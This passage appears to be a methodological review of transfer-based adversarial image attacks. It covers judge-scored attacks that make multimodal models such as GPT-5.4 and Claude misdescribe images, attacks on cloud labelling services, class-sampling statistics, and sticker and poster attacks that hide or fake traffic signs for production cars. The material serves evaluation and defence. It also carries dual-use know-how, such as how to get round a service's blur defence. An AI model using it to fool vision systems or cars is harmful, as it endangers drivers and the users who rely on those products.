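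The drop in success rate between the 0.7 and 0.9 thresholds may be due as much to the scoring scale as to the attack. If a score of exactly 0.9 fails, as a score of exactly 0.5 does in the main results, then only near-identical descriptions pass. Even two good descriptions of the same unaltered photograph might fail, since one may mention the weather and the other the background. Testers could check this by having the tested model describe each target image twice and scoring the two descriptions against each other. If such pairs passed the 0.9 threshold only 20% of the time, a 12% success rate for the attack would look impressive.

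The choice of threshold also affects comparisons. GPT-5.4 appears slightly more vulnerable than GPT-5.2 at 0.3 and clearly less vulnerable at 0.7. Yuan and colleagues write that the order of the attacks is consistent at all four thresholds, and FRA-Attack usually leads. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the second version of M-Attack overtakes it at 0.7 (48.6% against 45.5%) and at 0.9 (5.4% against 5.2%, a difference of two images in 1,000).

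As a check on the judge, Yuan and colleagues also counted keywords. GPT-4o chose up to three nouns from the description of the target image, and the researchers looked for these nouns or their synonyms in the description of the adversarial image. GPT-5.4's descriptions of FRA-Attack's images contained at least one keyword 73% of the time, most of them 52% of the time and all of them 20% of the time. Yuan and colleagues call this measure free of judgment, which slightly overstates its independence because a language model chooses the keywords. The check is still useful because anyone can recount the words. As with the similarity scores, the strictest criterion removes most of the successes.

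Average similarity needs no threshold. FRA-Attack's average score was 0.41 on GPT-5.4 and 0.61 on Claude Opus 4.6. But an average of 0.41 could come from many partial successes or from a mix of complete successes and complete failures, and these would mean very different things to a vendor. Publishing the full distribution of scores would let readers apply whatever threshold suits them.

Switching on the models' reasoning modes made little difference to FRA-Attack's success rate. At the 0.5 threshold, the rate changed from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning begins, so reasoning cannot recover the original picture.

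### Two research groups on the same models

The studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Jia, Qin and colleagues share two commercial models and several attacks, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether such results can be repeated. Both used 1,000 source photographs from the same competition, target images from the same collection, the same perturbation budget and the same judge.

| Attack and tested model | Yuan and colleagues | Jia, Qin and colleagues |
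|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 21.9% |
| FOA-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 29.6% |
| M-Attack, second version, GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| M-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| FOA-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.2% | 47.4% |
| M-Attack, second version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.9% | 63.0% |

No pair of figures differs by more than 2.3 points, even though the groups used different prompts and different surrogates (three encoders in one study and five in the other). Jia, Qin and colleagues also limited each description to 25 words and counted scores of exactly 0.5. Some of these differences may have cancelled out, but the agreement suggests that success rates from a judge model are reasonably stable when testers use similar images and the same scoring method.

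It also makes a comparison of the two groups' own attacks more credible. At the 0.5 threshold, IAU-FOA reached 67.2% on GPT-5.4 and FRA-Attack reached 44.5%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two were almost level, at 74.4% and 72.9%. IAU-FOA used two more surrogates, which may explain part of its lead on GPT-5.4.

The two papers report very different success rates for AdvDiffVLM, an older attack. Yuan and colleagues measured 0% on GPT-5.4 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 pairs, while Jia, Qin and colleagues measured 11.2% and 27.7%. The most likely reason is the perturbation budget. Yuan and colleagues limited every attack to a budget of 16, but Jia, Qin and colleagues ran AdvDiffVLM with its original settings, which do not keep to that limit. FRA-Attack's own results show that the budget strongly affects success. Its average success rate over three commercial models was 4% with a budget of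 4, 28% with 8, 60% with 16 and 80% with 32.

### Errors by the judge, and refusals

A judge model can accept a description that a person would reject, or reject one that a person would accept. If p is the true success rate, a the share of failures that the judge accepts and b the share of successes that it rejects, then the measured rate r is

r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, which gives p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b).

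Suppose a is 5% and b is 10%. A true rate of 60% is measured as 56%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a true rate of 3% is measured as about 7.6%, more than double. False acceptances therefore distort the measured rate most when success is rare, as it is for a robust model or under a strict criterion. A tester can estimate a and b by having people score a random sample of the same descriptions without seeing the judge's scores.

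Failed attacks give a partial estimate of *a* without human raters. Yuan and colleagues ran four older attacks, each on 100 pairs, against the six commercial models in the threshold table. At the 0.5 threshold, these attacks succeeded 6 times in 2,400 attempts, so the judge very rarely accepts descriptions of unrelated pictures. At 0.3 they succeeded up to 9% of the time, and a tester who uses that threshold should allow for a similar baseline success rate. The estimate does not cover descriptions that partly resemble the target, and strong attacks produce many of those.

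The four failed attacks scored much higher on one open model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, where they succeeded 54% to 68% of the time at the 0.3 threshold and 9% to 16% of the time at 0.5. At 0.9, the best of them reached 10.0% and FRA-Attack reached 9.5%, so a strong attack did no better than one that almost never works on other models. At 0.5, FRA-Attack's 28.0% was 12 points above the best failed attack.

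Refusals are one possible cause of an oddly high similarity score for unrelated pictures. If a model gives the same stock reply to both pictures, such as an apology or an error message, the judge compares two identical texts and should give them a high score. If the model refuses only the adversarial image, the judge compares a refusal with a real description, and the attack counts as a failure. Whether or not this happened with Gemma, a tester can guard against both errors by recording refusals separately and reporting their share. A refusal triggered by an altered photograph of a church is also a finding, because the attack has made the product unusable for that picture.

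### Hidden processing, updates and repeated runs

A service may process an image before passing it to its model, and this can raise or lower the attack's success rate. Yuan and colleagues simulated this by processing the FRA-Attack images before submitting them. The table gives success rates at the 0.5 threshold on 100 pairs.

| Processing before submission | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
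|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |
| Central crop, enlarged to full size | 59% | 83% | 63% |

A blur too weak to bother most viewers nearly eliminated FRA-Attack's effect on GPT-5.4. Cropping the image seems to have made the attack more effective, perhaps because FRA-Attack matches random crops while it builds the image. IAU-FOA was more resistant to image processing. Across six commercial models, its average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression and to 60.5% with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

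If a vendor routinely blurs uploads, a tester may find a low success rate even though the underlying model is easy to fool. The blur protects the product for now, but an attacker who suspects it could include blurring among the random transformations used during the attack, and the vendor would then depend on the model alone. The tester's own software can also affect the result. Saving an adversarial example as a JPEG compresses it before the service receives it, so a lossless format is safer.

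Services also change over time. Mao and colleagues note Amazon's statement that Rekognition continues to learn from new data, so the same upload might receive different labels a month later. A vendor that trained on a tester's uploads would change the system during the test. Mao and colleagues told the companies about their experiment, partly so that nobody would use the uploaded images, and received confirmation from Amazon and Baidu.

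A vendor can update a model without renaming it, so a product name does not reliably identify the version tested. Testers can check for changes by submitting the same small set of clean and adversarial images at the start and end of a test. If the responses to the clean images have changed, the system has probably changed too. The judge, GPT-4o, needs the same check because OpenAI can also revise or withdraw it. Testers who keep the raw responses, as Mao and colleagues did, can at least rescore old and new results with the same judge.

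Success rates vary between runs even when the service has not changed. Yuan and colleagues report that rates moved by 2 to 3 percentage points when they repeated the attack with different random crops. The choice of images adds more variation. With a true rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for 1,000 image pairs and about 10 points for 100. Yuan and colleagues say that their 100-pair results match their 1,000-pair results within 3 points, which is true of the average over three models but not of every model. The success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 82.0% on the 100 pairs and 76.8% on the 1,000.

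A multimodal model may describe the same picture differently each time a tester submits it. If each submission has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A tester who counts an image as successful if any of five attempts works would report 83%, while one who averages the attempts would report 30%. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep uploading the same file, and the lower one when the attacker gets a single chance.

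## What the results say about classes that were not tested

A cloud service may have thousands of labels, but testers usually try only a few. Suppose a tester alters 100 photographs so that a surrogate model labels each one a parachute, and the service never does. The service may be robust here, or the attack may have been weak. Either way, the result is little evidence about untested classes such as goose or cannon. A success is easier to interpret. If the service labels one altered photograph of a church a parachute, but not the clean photograph, the weakness exists regardless of the results for the other 99.

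### What a failed attack leaves open

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, includes one team's conclusion that its targeted attack "does not transfer well and is not robust". The team had left random image transformations out of that attack because, in its experiments, they lowered success even on the surrogate. Liu, Peng and colleagues later built an attack, S4ST, around such transformations and tested it on photographs from the same contest. Using a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they got Inception-v4 to output the target class for 93.0% of the images, and two adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 to do so for 42.3% and 20.7%. The 2018 team had held out these same three types of model to measure transfer, so the models were already vulnerable when the team's attack failed to reveal it.

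Theory is one-sided too. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, prove that, with high probability,

failure rate on the tested model ≤ failure rate on the surrogate + D + a small term

where D is the largest share of the altered images on which any two competent classifiers disagree. If the attack fails on 5% of images on the surrogate and D is 10%, it fails on at most about 15% on the tested model. If D is 95%, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. At no value does it show that an attack must fail. Nobody can search all competent classifiers for the largest disagreement, so Zhao and colleagues estimate it with two networks, which can only understate it. Their attack, M3D, trains a generator to fool two surrogates while training the surrogates to disagree about its images.

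### Source classes, target classes and pairs

A targeted attack involves the class in the photograph and the class that the attacker wants reported. With 1,000 classes there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 such pairs, counting goose-to-cannon and cannon-to-goose separately because they are different tests.

Two tests can cover about the same number of source-target pairs but very different numbers of target classes. For their main test of TTP, Naseer and colleagues altered 49,950 ImageNet photographs towards each of ten target classes. The resulting images, almost half a million, include every source class but cover only 9,990 pairs, or 1%, and only 1% of the target classes. Each run of the largest test in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) used 10,000 photographs, each with a target drawn at random from all 1,000 classes. A run therefore also covered at most about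 1% of the pairs, but it covered nearly all the target classes. With about ten photographs per target, such a run gives a good overall average but a poor estimate for any single class.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the source class, which is what the clean photograph shows. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes attacks on models that share no labels with the surrogate. The attacker aims at a related class in the surrogate, such as a lizard, to make the tested model classify the image as a snake. The source classes that worked best for one target did not work best for another.

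The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on how far the target class is from the original. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) gives the example of a cat, which is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. Results therefore fluctuate when researchers choose the target class at random. The paper instead proposes choosing targets by rank, such as the second-ranked class. This makes comparisons between attacks steadier, but a test that targets only second-ranked classes covers mostly easy pairs.

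Testing every pair of true class and intended wrong class is feasible only for short lists of classes. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports such a test for ten classes, with five images for each of the 90 pairs. It concerns poisoning, in which the attacker plants doctored images in a model's training data. The attack did much worse when the intended wrong class was airplane or deer. The same test for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 4,995,000 images. One graphics card could make them in 84 days at S4ST's speed of 1.45 seconds per image, but few services would accept that many uploads.

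The best way to summarise the pairs of source and target classes depends on who chooses the photograph. An attacker who uploads their own picture can pick the source class that works best, so the relevant figure for each target is the highest rate over source classes. Someone who alters a roadside sign can't choose the source class.

An untargeted test has no target classes to cover, but the model still assigns each successful adversarial example to a particular wrong class. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), many studies of untargeted transfer never examine which classes those are. If the model mistakes most photographs of one dog breed for a similar breed, a high success rate may show only that it confuses dog breeds.

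### One average, many possible patterns

Suppose an attack averages a 16% success rate over 1,000 target classes, roughly the average that Sun and colleagues report for GAKer on unknown classes. The attack might succeed 16% of the time on every class, or it might always succeed on 160 classes and never on the other 840. In the first case, every class is at risk. In the second, the vendor can look for what the 160 vulnerable classes have in common, and this attack does not endanger anyone who depends on the other 840.

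Measured rates differ widely between classes. On a ResNet classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Xu and colleagues reached 95.3% with "bicycle" as the target, 87.0% with "tiger", 82.4% with "motorcycle", 65.3% with "cup" and 14.6% with "road". The low rate for "road" cannot be inferred from the mean of 69%. "Road" was also the hardest target of the five on two other classifiers. Xu and colleagues suggest that models recognise some classes by colours or coarse patterns, which are difficult to reproduce in adversarial examples.

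Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread on Google Cloud Vision. They tested two generators, M3D and the older TTP, both trained on ResNet-50 surrogates, and submitted 100 adversarial examples from each generator for each of five target classes. They counted an image as a success if any of the ten labels returned was on their list for the target class.

| Target class | M3D | TTP | Labels counted as the target |
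|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 61% | 25% | "Dog" or "Companion dog" |
| Street sign | 47% | 26% | "Street sign" or "Signage" |
| Goose | 37% | 4% | "Goose" or its plural |
| Grey owl | 24% | 0% | "Owl" or either of two owl species |
| Parachute | 23% | 4% | "Parachute" only |

The gap between 23% for parachute and 61% for bulldog is partly due to scoring. "Dog" counted as a bulldog, so an attack succeeded if the service reported any dog. About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so if the photographs came from the whole of ImageNet, about 12% of them would have been labeled "dog" without any attack. The paper gives no rate for clean photographs.

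The grey owl results show that a failed attack can make a service look safer than it is. After TTP's 0 successes in 100, a tester could say with 95% confidence that TTP works on fewer than 3% of such images. That limit would be sound for TTP but badly wrong for Google's service, since M3D succeeded 24 times.

M3D's average over the five classes is 38.4%, with a margin of error of about 4 points if its 500 images are treated as independent. As an estimate of the average over all classes, however, it rests on a sample of only five classes, whose rates differ so much that the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 58%. Even that range generously assumes the classes were chosen at random. Testing more images per class would barely narrow the interval.

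A class that is easy for one attack or service may be hard for another. Liu, Peng and colleagues tried five target classes, three of which Zhao and colleagues also used, on the image services of Google, Microsoft (Azure) and Baidu. The table gives their results for SASD-WS, an older attack that first retrains its surrogate on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

| Target class | Google | Azure | Baidu |
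|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 2% | 39% | 79% |
| Goose | 68% | 65% | 88% |
| Parachute | 65% | 62% | 83% |
| Hippopotamus | 63% | 94% | 96% |
| Cannon | 57% | 65% | 98% |

"Street sign" was M3D's second-best target on Google, at 47%, and by far the worst for SASD-WS. The service may have changed between the two studies, and the accepted labels differed. Zhao and colleagues accepted "Signage", while the later list for Google had "sign", "street name sign" and "electronic signage". If Google usually returned plain "Signage", the different labels alone could explain most of the gap in results.

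The same paper contains better evidence that some classes are harder to imitate. Liu, Peng and colleagues also tested four multimodal models with four attacks, counting single-surrogate and multi-surrogate S4ST separately. "Street sign" had the lowest attack success rate of the five classes in 14 of the 16 combinations. However, all the attacks used surrogates trained on ImageNet, which may have learned to recognize street signs in an unusual way. In that case, the low rates would come from the surrogates rather than from any resistance in the tested models.

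### Drawing classes at random

A tester can say something about untested classes if chance picks the ones to test. Let q be the share of classes on which the attack would work, by a standard fixed in advance. If the tester draws m classes at random and the attack works on none of them, the largest q still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − q)^m = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

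| Classes drawn, all resistant | Share of all classes that could still be vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If ten classes chosen at random from a list of 1,000 all resist attack, as many as 257 classes on the list could plausibly still be vulnerable. If 300 are tested and all resist, the limit falls to eight. Small samples are no more precise when some attacks succeed. If three of ten random classes are vulnerable, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

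The formula assumes that the tester can recognise a vulnerable class, which takes enough images. If the attack works on 5% of the images aimed at a class, 20 images will all fail 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so the tester will detect the class only 64% of the time. Dividing the bound by 0.64 corrects for the missed classes. With 300 classes and 20 images each, this raises the bound from 1% to about 1.5%. Using the same 6,000 images on 60 classes, with 100 images each, would give 4.9%. Testing many classes with few images each is therefore better for estimating how many classes are vulnerable.

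Drawing pairs at random works the same way, but if the attack fails on 300 random pairs, up to 1% of all pairs, or about 9,900, could still be vulnerable. That is enough to include nine target classes that the attack can produce from a photograph of any other class.

This arithmetic does not apply to classes that the tester picked by hand. The 5% in the formula is the probability that a random draw misses every vulnerable class, and a hand-picked set has no such probability. If the tester picks ten animals and the attack works only on vehicles, the attack will fail on all ten, even if vehicles make up a third of the list. Picking by hand is still sensible when some labels matter more than others. A tester of a service that screens pictures for weapons should try every weapon label, report those results separately and sample the rest at random.

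Results on a random sample of classes can also become less representative as researchers reuse the sample. Many papers use the same ten targets: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* sampled ten classes at random in 2020, then repeated the test with all 1,000 classes to show that the ten were representative, and got closely matching results. Naseer and colleagues reused that set-up so that readers could compare attacks directly, and others followed. But researchers who keep whichever design does best on the same ten classes will gradually favour designs that suit those ten. Naseer and colleagues' second test partly avoids this by using 100 targets, one from each of 100 groups of ten classes.

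### What an any-class generator can assess

Sun and colleagues argue that generators with a fixed list of targets limit the "comprehensive assessment" of a model, and they present GAKer as a general tool for finding deficiencies in a wider range of classes. GAKer does remove one obstacle, because it takes a picture as its target. A tester can therefore try every class for which a picture exists, rather than having to test only a sample.

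But testing a class with the generator can reveal little about the model. GAKer averaged a 5.85% success rate on Inception-v3 for its 800 unknown classes. S4ST, which also used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, reached 85.9% on Inception-v3 with the contest's photographs and target labels. The differences in images and targets are unlikely to explain an 80-point gap. A tester who used only GAKer would have described Inception-v3 as fairly robust on those 800 classes, although a better attack can probably make the model predict most of them.

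Results on the surrogate help show whether an attack failed because the generator is weak or because the class is robust. GAKer hardly ever produced some of the unknown classes, even on the ResNet-50 it was trained to fool. That network has no defence, and the iterative attack SU produced the known target classes on it 99.45% of the time, so the failures are almost certainly due to GAKer. If GAKer also fails to produce those classes on another system, the tester has learned nothing about that system and should record them as "not tested".

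The tester can then try other target pictures for these classes and, if those fail too, an unrelated attack. S4ST would need about six and a half hours on one graphics card to process 20 images in each of 800 classes, provided the surrogate was trained on those classes. Using both similar and dissimilar surrogates, as Cox and Bunzel recommend, also makes a failed attack more informative, though a class that every surrogate represents poorly will still look safe.

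### Hidden label lists and free text

Outsiders often cannot see the list of classes they want to sample. Richards and colleagues point out that some production models have millions of classes, and a few have as many as 100 million. Companies may also try out new labels in a live product before announcing them.

The sampling formula does not include the length of the list, so if 300 random labels all resist the attack, the bound on the share of vulnerable labels is about 1% whether the list has 10,000 entries or a million. But it is difficult to draw at random from a list the tester can't see. A tester who draws from ImageNet's classes instead can make claims only about the labels that correspond to those classes.

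Testers can partly remedy this by submitting a large and varied set of clean pictures, recording every label returned, and sampling from those labels. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the share of labels still missing by dividing the number of labels seen exactly once by the total number recorded, counting repeats. If 10,000 photographs return 50,000 labels, 1,000 of which appear only once, then about 2% of the labels the service gives to such photographs, counting repeats, are not yet on the tester's list. That 2% could still include thousands of different rare labels.

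A multimodal model has no fixed list of classes. It can give countless answers for one picture, such as a dog on a sofa, a sad dog or the brand of the sofa. Liu, Peng and colleagues therefore asked the model to describe the picture and then choose from six labels, listed in random order: the correct one, the target and four others from ImageNet. For clean photographs, the open model Qwen3-VL chose the correct label 99% of the time and never the target. For images S4ST made with a single surrogate, it chose the target between 43% (street sign) and 85% (hippopotamus) of the time, depending on the target. This gives a clear rate for each class, but choosing "hippopotamus" from six options is easier than naming it in a free description.

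Testers who score free descriptions can instead define a collection of target pictures and draw from it at random. The sampling formula then applies to pictures, and if the attack fails on all 300 pictures drawn, it would work for at most about 1% of the collection. A collection of everyday photographs contains few passports, X-rays or pages of text, so the bound does not extend to those kinds of picture.

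### Stating what a test covered

A paper can leave it unclear how many classes were tested. Zhao and colleagues describe their main experiment as though all 1,000 classes served as targets in turn. Liu, Peng and colleagues put the training time of M3D at about ten hours per target class, so training for all 1,000 on one graphics card would have taken more than a year for each surrogate. The TTP figures in the same table as M3D's come from a test with ten targets, so M3D's probably do too.

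A report on a transfer test should therefore state:

- which list the classes came from, when the tester collected it, and what it is known to leave out;
- who or what chose the classes, with the random seed if it was a draw and the reasons if it was a person, and whether anyone had tuned the attack on them;
- how many source classes, target classes and ordered pairs the test included, with the number of images for each;
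- the result for every class, including the zeros, next to the labels accepted for it and the rate for clean photographs;
- how often the attack succeeded on the surrogate for each class, and below what rate the tester counts the class as untested;
- the definition of a vulnerable class, and the resulting interval for the share of vulnerable classes if the draw was random.

In an invented example, a tester collects 4,200 labels from a service and draws 300 at random. For each of the 300, the tester alters 20 photographs of other randomly chosen classes to try to make the service return that label. The attack succeeds at least once for 41 labels, none of which the service returns for the unaltered photographs. The tester can report that, with 20 photographs per label, this attack produces between about 10% and 18% of the labels on the full list. For 22 of the remaining 259 labels, the attack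 also failed on the surrogate. These belong in a separate column, because a failure on both models isn't evidence that the service resists the attack.

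## From a misread image to a failed product

A cloud service that returns a wrong label has already failed its customer, but in a car the recognition model is only one component. As the car approaches a road sign, its camera takes perhaps 20 pictures a second, a model searches each picture for signs, and other software decides what to show on the dashboard or whether to brake. The model can miss a STOP sign in half of the pictures without the driver noticing anything. If it detects a nonexistent sign in just a few pictures, however, the car may still act on it.

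Researchers have tested two main kinds of attack on traffic-sign recognition. In a hiding attack, someone puts stickers on a real sign so that the model no longer detects it. In an appearing attack, someone displays a printed pattern that the model detects as a road sign, though most people do not see it as one. Neither attack keeps to a perturbation budget in the usual sense, because the attacker controls only the printed surface, while distance, light and viewing angle change the pixels the camera records.

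### Thirty hiding attacks on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They list five candidate cars, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but by agreement with the manufacturers do not reveal which four they tested.

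Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the only hiding attacks whose designers had shown transfer between models in the physical world. None had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the original surrogates, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). Faulty copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

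The car tests used versions of each attack made on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. YOLO v5 finds and classifies signs in a single pass over the picture, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. Two of the cars recognise STOP signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three attacks and two surrogates, give 30 combinations.

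The researchers tested each combination three times by driving towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They judged the attacks by what the dashboard displayed, since drivers of these cars never see the model's output for each picture. An attack on a STOP sign succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign before the car passed it. An attack on a 25 mph sign succeeded if the dashboard did not show the limit when the car passed the sign, because these cars display a new limit only once it applies. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

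Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes hid the STOP sign from the same car, one with RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB made on YOLO v5. The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed production car in its own paper, but it failed in every run here. RP2, one of the two attacks that worked, had the lowest, 18.9%.

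Three runs are very few. If they are independent and all fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, and if all three succeed, it could be as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues reply that each drive gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that the result never changed between runs. More runs would probably have given the same result, but they would have tested only the same print in much the same light. Wang and colleagues estimate that thirty runs of each sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, and that the light would have changed completely in that time.

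Pooling the 84 failed drives from the 28 failed combinations doesn't solve this problem. If all 28 had the same success rate, that rate would be below 3.5%, but success rates clearly differ between combinations, since two others worked every time.

The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of all five candidate brands to get this figure, although they tested only four. Without the untested brand, the share is between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. This range also assumes that every model a brand sells recognises signs in the same way.

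### Cars that remember signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of an unaltered sign, which they showed for one or three seconds and then hid for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, so these cars apparently store a sign's type and position and clear them only after passing it. Wang and colleagues call this behavior spatial memorization.

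A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could store the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent, and an attack has a 90% chance of success at each. A hiding attack would conceal a real sign throughout with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An appearing attack would almost certainly plant a false sign, since it would fail with probability 0.1¹⁰. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, an appearing attack would have a 65% chance of planting a sign.

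Wang and colleagues turn this into two measures of success for the whole system. They divide the distance d over which the model can normally detect the sign into n stretches, and measure the share fᵢ of pictures in each stretch on which the attack succeeds. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, it has d/(vt) opportunities to do so, or d/(nvt) in each stretch. The success rates are then

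hiding: SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

appearing: SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

where Π means that the terms for all stretches are multiplied together, and fᵢ is the rate for the kind of attack in question.

The researchers recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks with printed STOP signs outdoors, at distances of up to 30 metres. The storage time in commercial cars is unknown, so they averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. In the table, "known model" means the model used to build the attack, and the other columns give averages over six other models.

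| Hiding attack | Known model, per picture | Known model, SysHA | Other models, per picture | Other models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On its known model, RP2 hid the sign in every picture taken from 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres. A low rate at even one range of distances makes the product low. Oddly, RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA scores on the other models than on the known ones, possibly because one or two of the six are easy to fool at every distance, which raises the average a lot.

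SIB also has an appearing version, and which version ranks higher depends on the measure. Per picture on the known model, the hiding version looked about three times as effective. For the whole system, the appearing version scored 87.6% on the known model and 64.2% on the others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding version. A refinement can also look useful per picture but add little for the whole system. One proposed with SIB nests a small pattern for short distances inside a large one for long distances. Adding this to an appearing version of RP2 raised its success per picture from under 70% to over 80%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

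The formulas also show a trade-off for manufacturers. If a car has to see a sign for longer before storing it, t goes up and the number of opportunities goes down. This makes false signs harder to plant but real signs easier to hide.

Both formulas treat the opportunities as independent, but attacks on successive pictures of the same print in the same light tend to succeed or fail together. Hiding a sign is therefore probably easier than SysHA suggests, and planting a false one is probably harder than SysAA suggests.

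The attack's success also depends on the car's speed. With a detection distance of 30 metres, a storage time of a quarter of a second and a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each opportunity, a car at 30 mph has about nine opportunities to store the sign, and the attack succeeds 39% of the time. At 5 mph the car has about 54 opportunities, and the success rate falls to 0.3%. The researchers chose 5 mph for safety, but their own model suggests that the same stickers might have hidden more signs at ordinary speeds.

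### How much memory explains

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% is unrelated to the cars. When Wang and colleagues tested the three attacks on their own six models, the average success rate per picture was only 39.1%, mainly because FTE's rate was 35.7% instead of the published 89.8%. Accounting for memory lowers the average to 12.6%, fairly close to the result on the cars. They take this as a sign that memory may be a major factor.

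The results for individual cars fit that explanation less well.

| Car and sign | Does the car remember signs? | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, STOP | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, STOP | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Car 1 resisted every attack even though it is the only car without a memory. Car 2 has a memory and was the only car to fail. Four cars are too few to show that memory gives no protection, and the argument that it should is sound. But something else must have protected Car 1, perhaps a model that has little in common with the two surrogates. Wang and colleagues speculate that Car 2's manufacturer made STOP detection less sensitive to avoid false alarms, or that the car uses an older model.

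Other cars may have further protection that this test could not reveal. A car that compares its camera's readings with a map could notice that the camera had missed a STOP sign, but the researchers had just put up the test sign in a car park, so it would not be on any map. Wang and colleagues looked up 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, including all those tested, found no mention of any source other than the camera.

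### Wrong speeds and false signs

An earlier test on a single car had a much higher success rate. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would detect a different limit. They used only greys so that the changes looked like wear or sun damage. They drove an unnamed production car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and read the recognition system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

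That 40% applies to signs that had passed a demanding selection. The researchers generated about 1,500 candidates on their own classifiers, displayed them on a television and photographed them from distances of 7 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees. They then ran the photographs through a second classifier that they had not used to make the signs. They kept about 100 candidates that it misread from more than 90% of the positions where it read the clean sign correctly, and chose the final set by hand. Before this screening, they had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on the car. This is still a transfer attack, because they did not use the car to select the signs, but the 40% figure is little guide to how often unselected signs would work.

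The two tests also score a lack of response in opposite ways. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car did not respond to the altered sign at all, because ignoring a suspicious sign is sensible. In a hiding attack, no response is what the attacker wants. Morgulis and colleagues did count an attack as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute, which some signs caused for reasons they could not determine.

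Memory affects a misread sign differently from a hidden one. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that cause misreadings, but they point out that the result depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, when the car first reads the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign determines the result, so an attack that works only from close up may be enough.

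*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper that shares two authors with the NDSS study, tested appearing attacks on production cars. The team used an image generator to draw pictures such as a STOP sign with a ghost in place of the word. Their method, DiffSign, adjusts each picture until YOLO v5 detects the intended sign, while also steering it toward a description that leaves out the original sign's features. The team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square.

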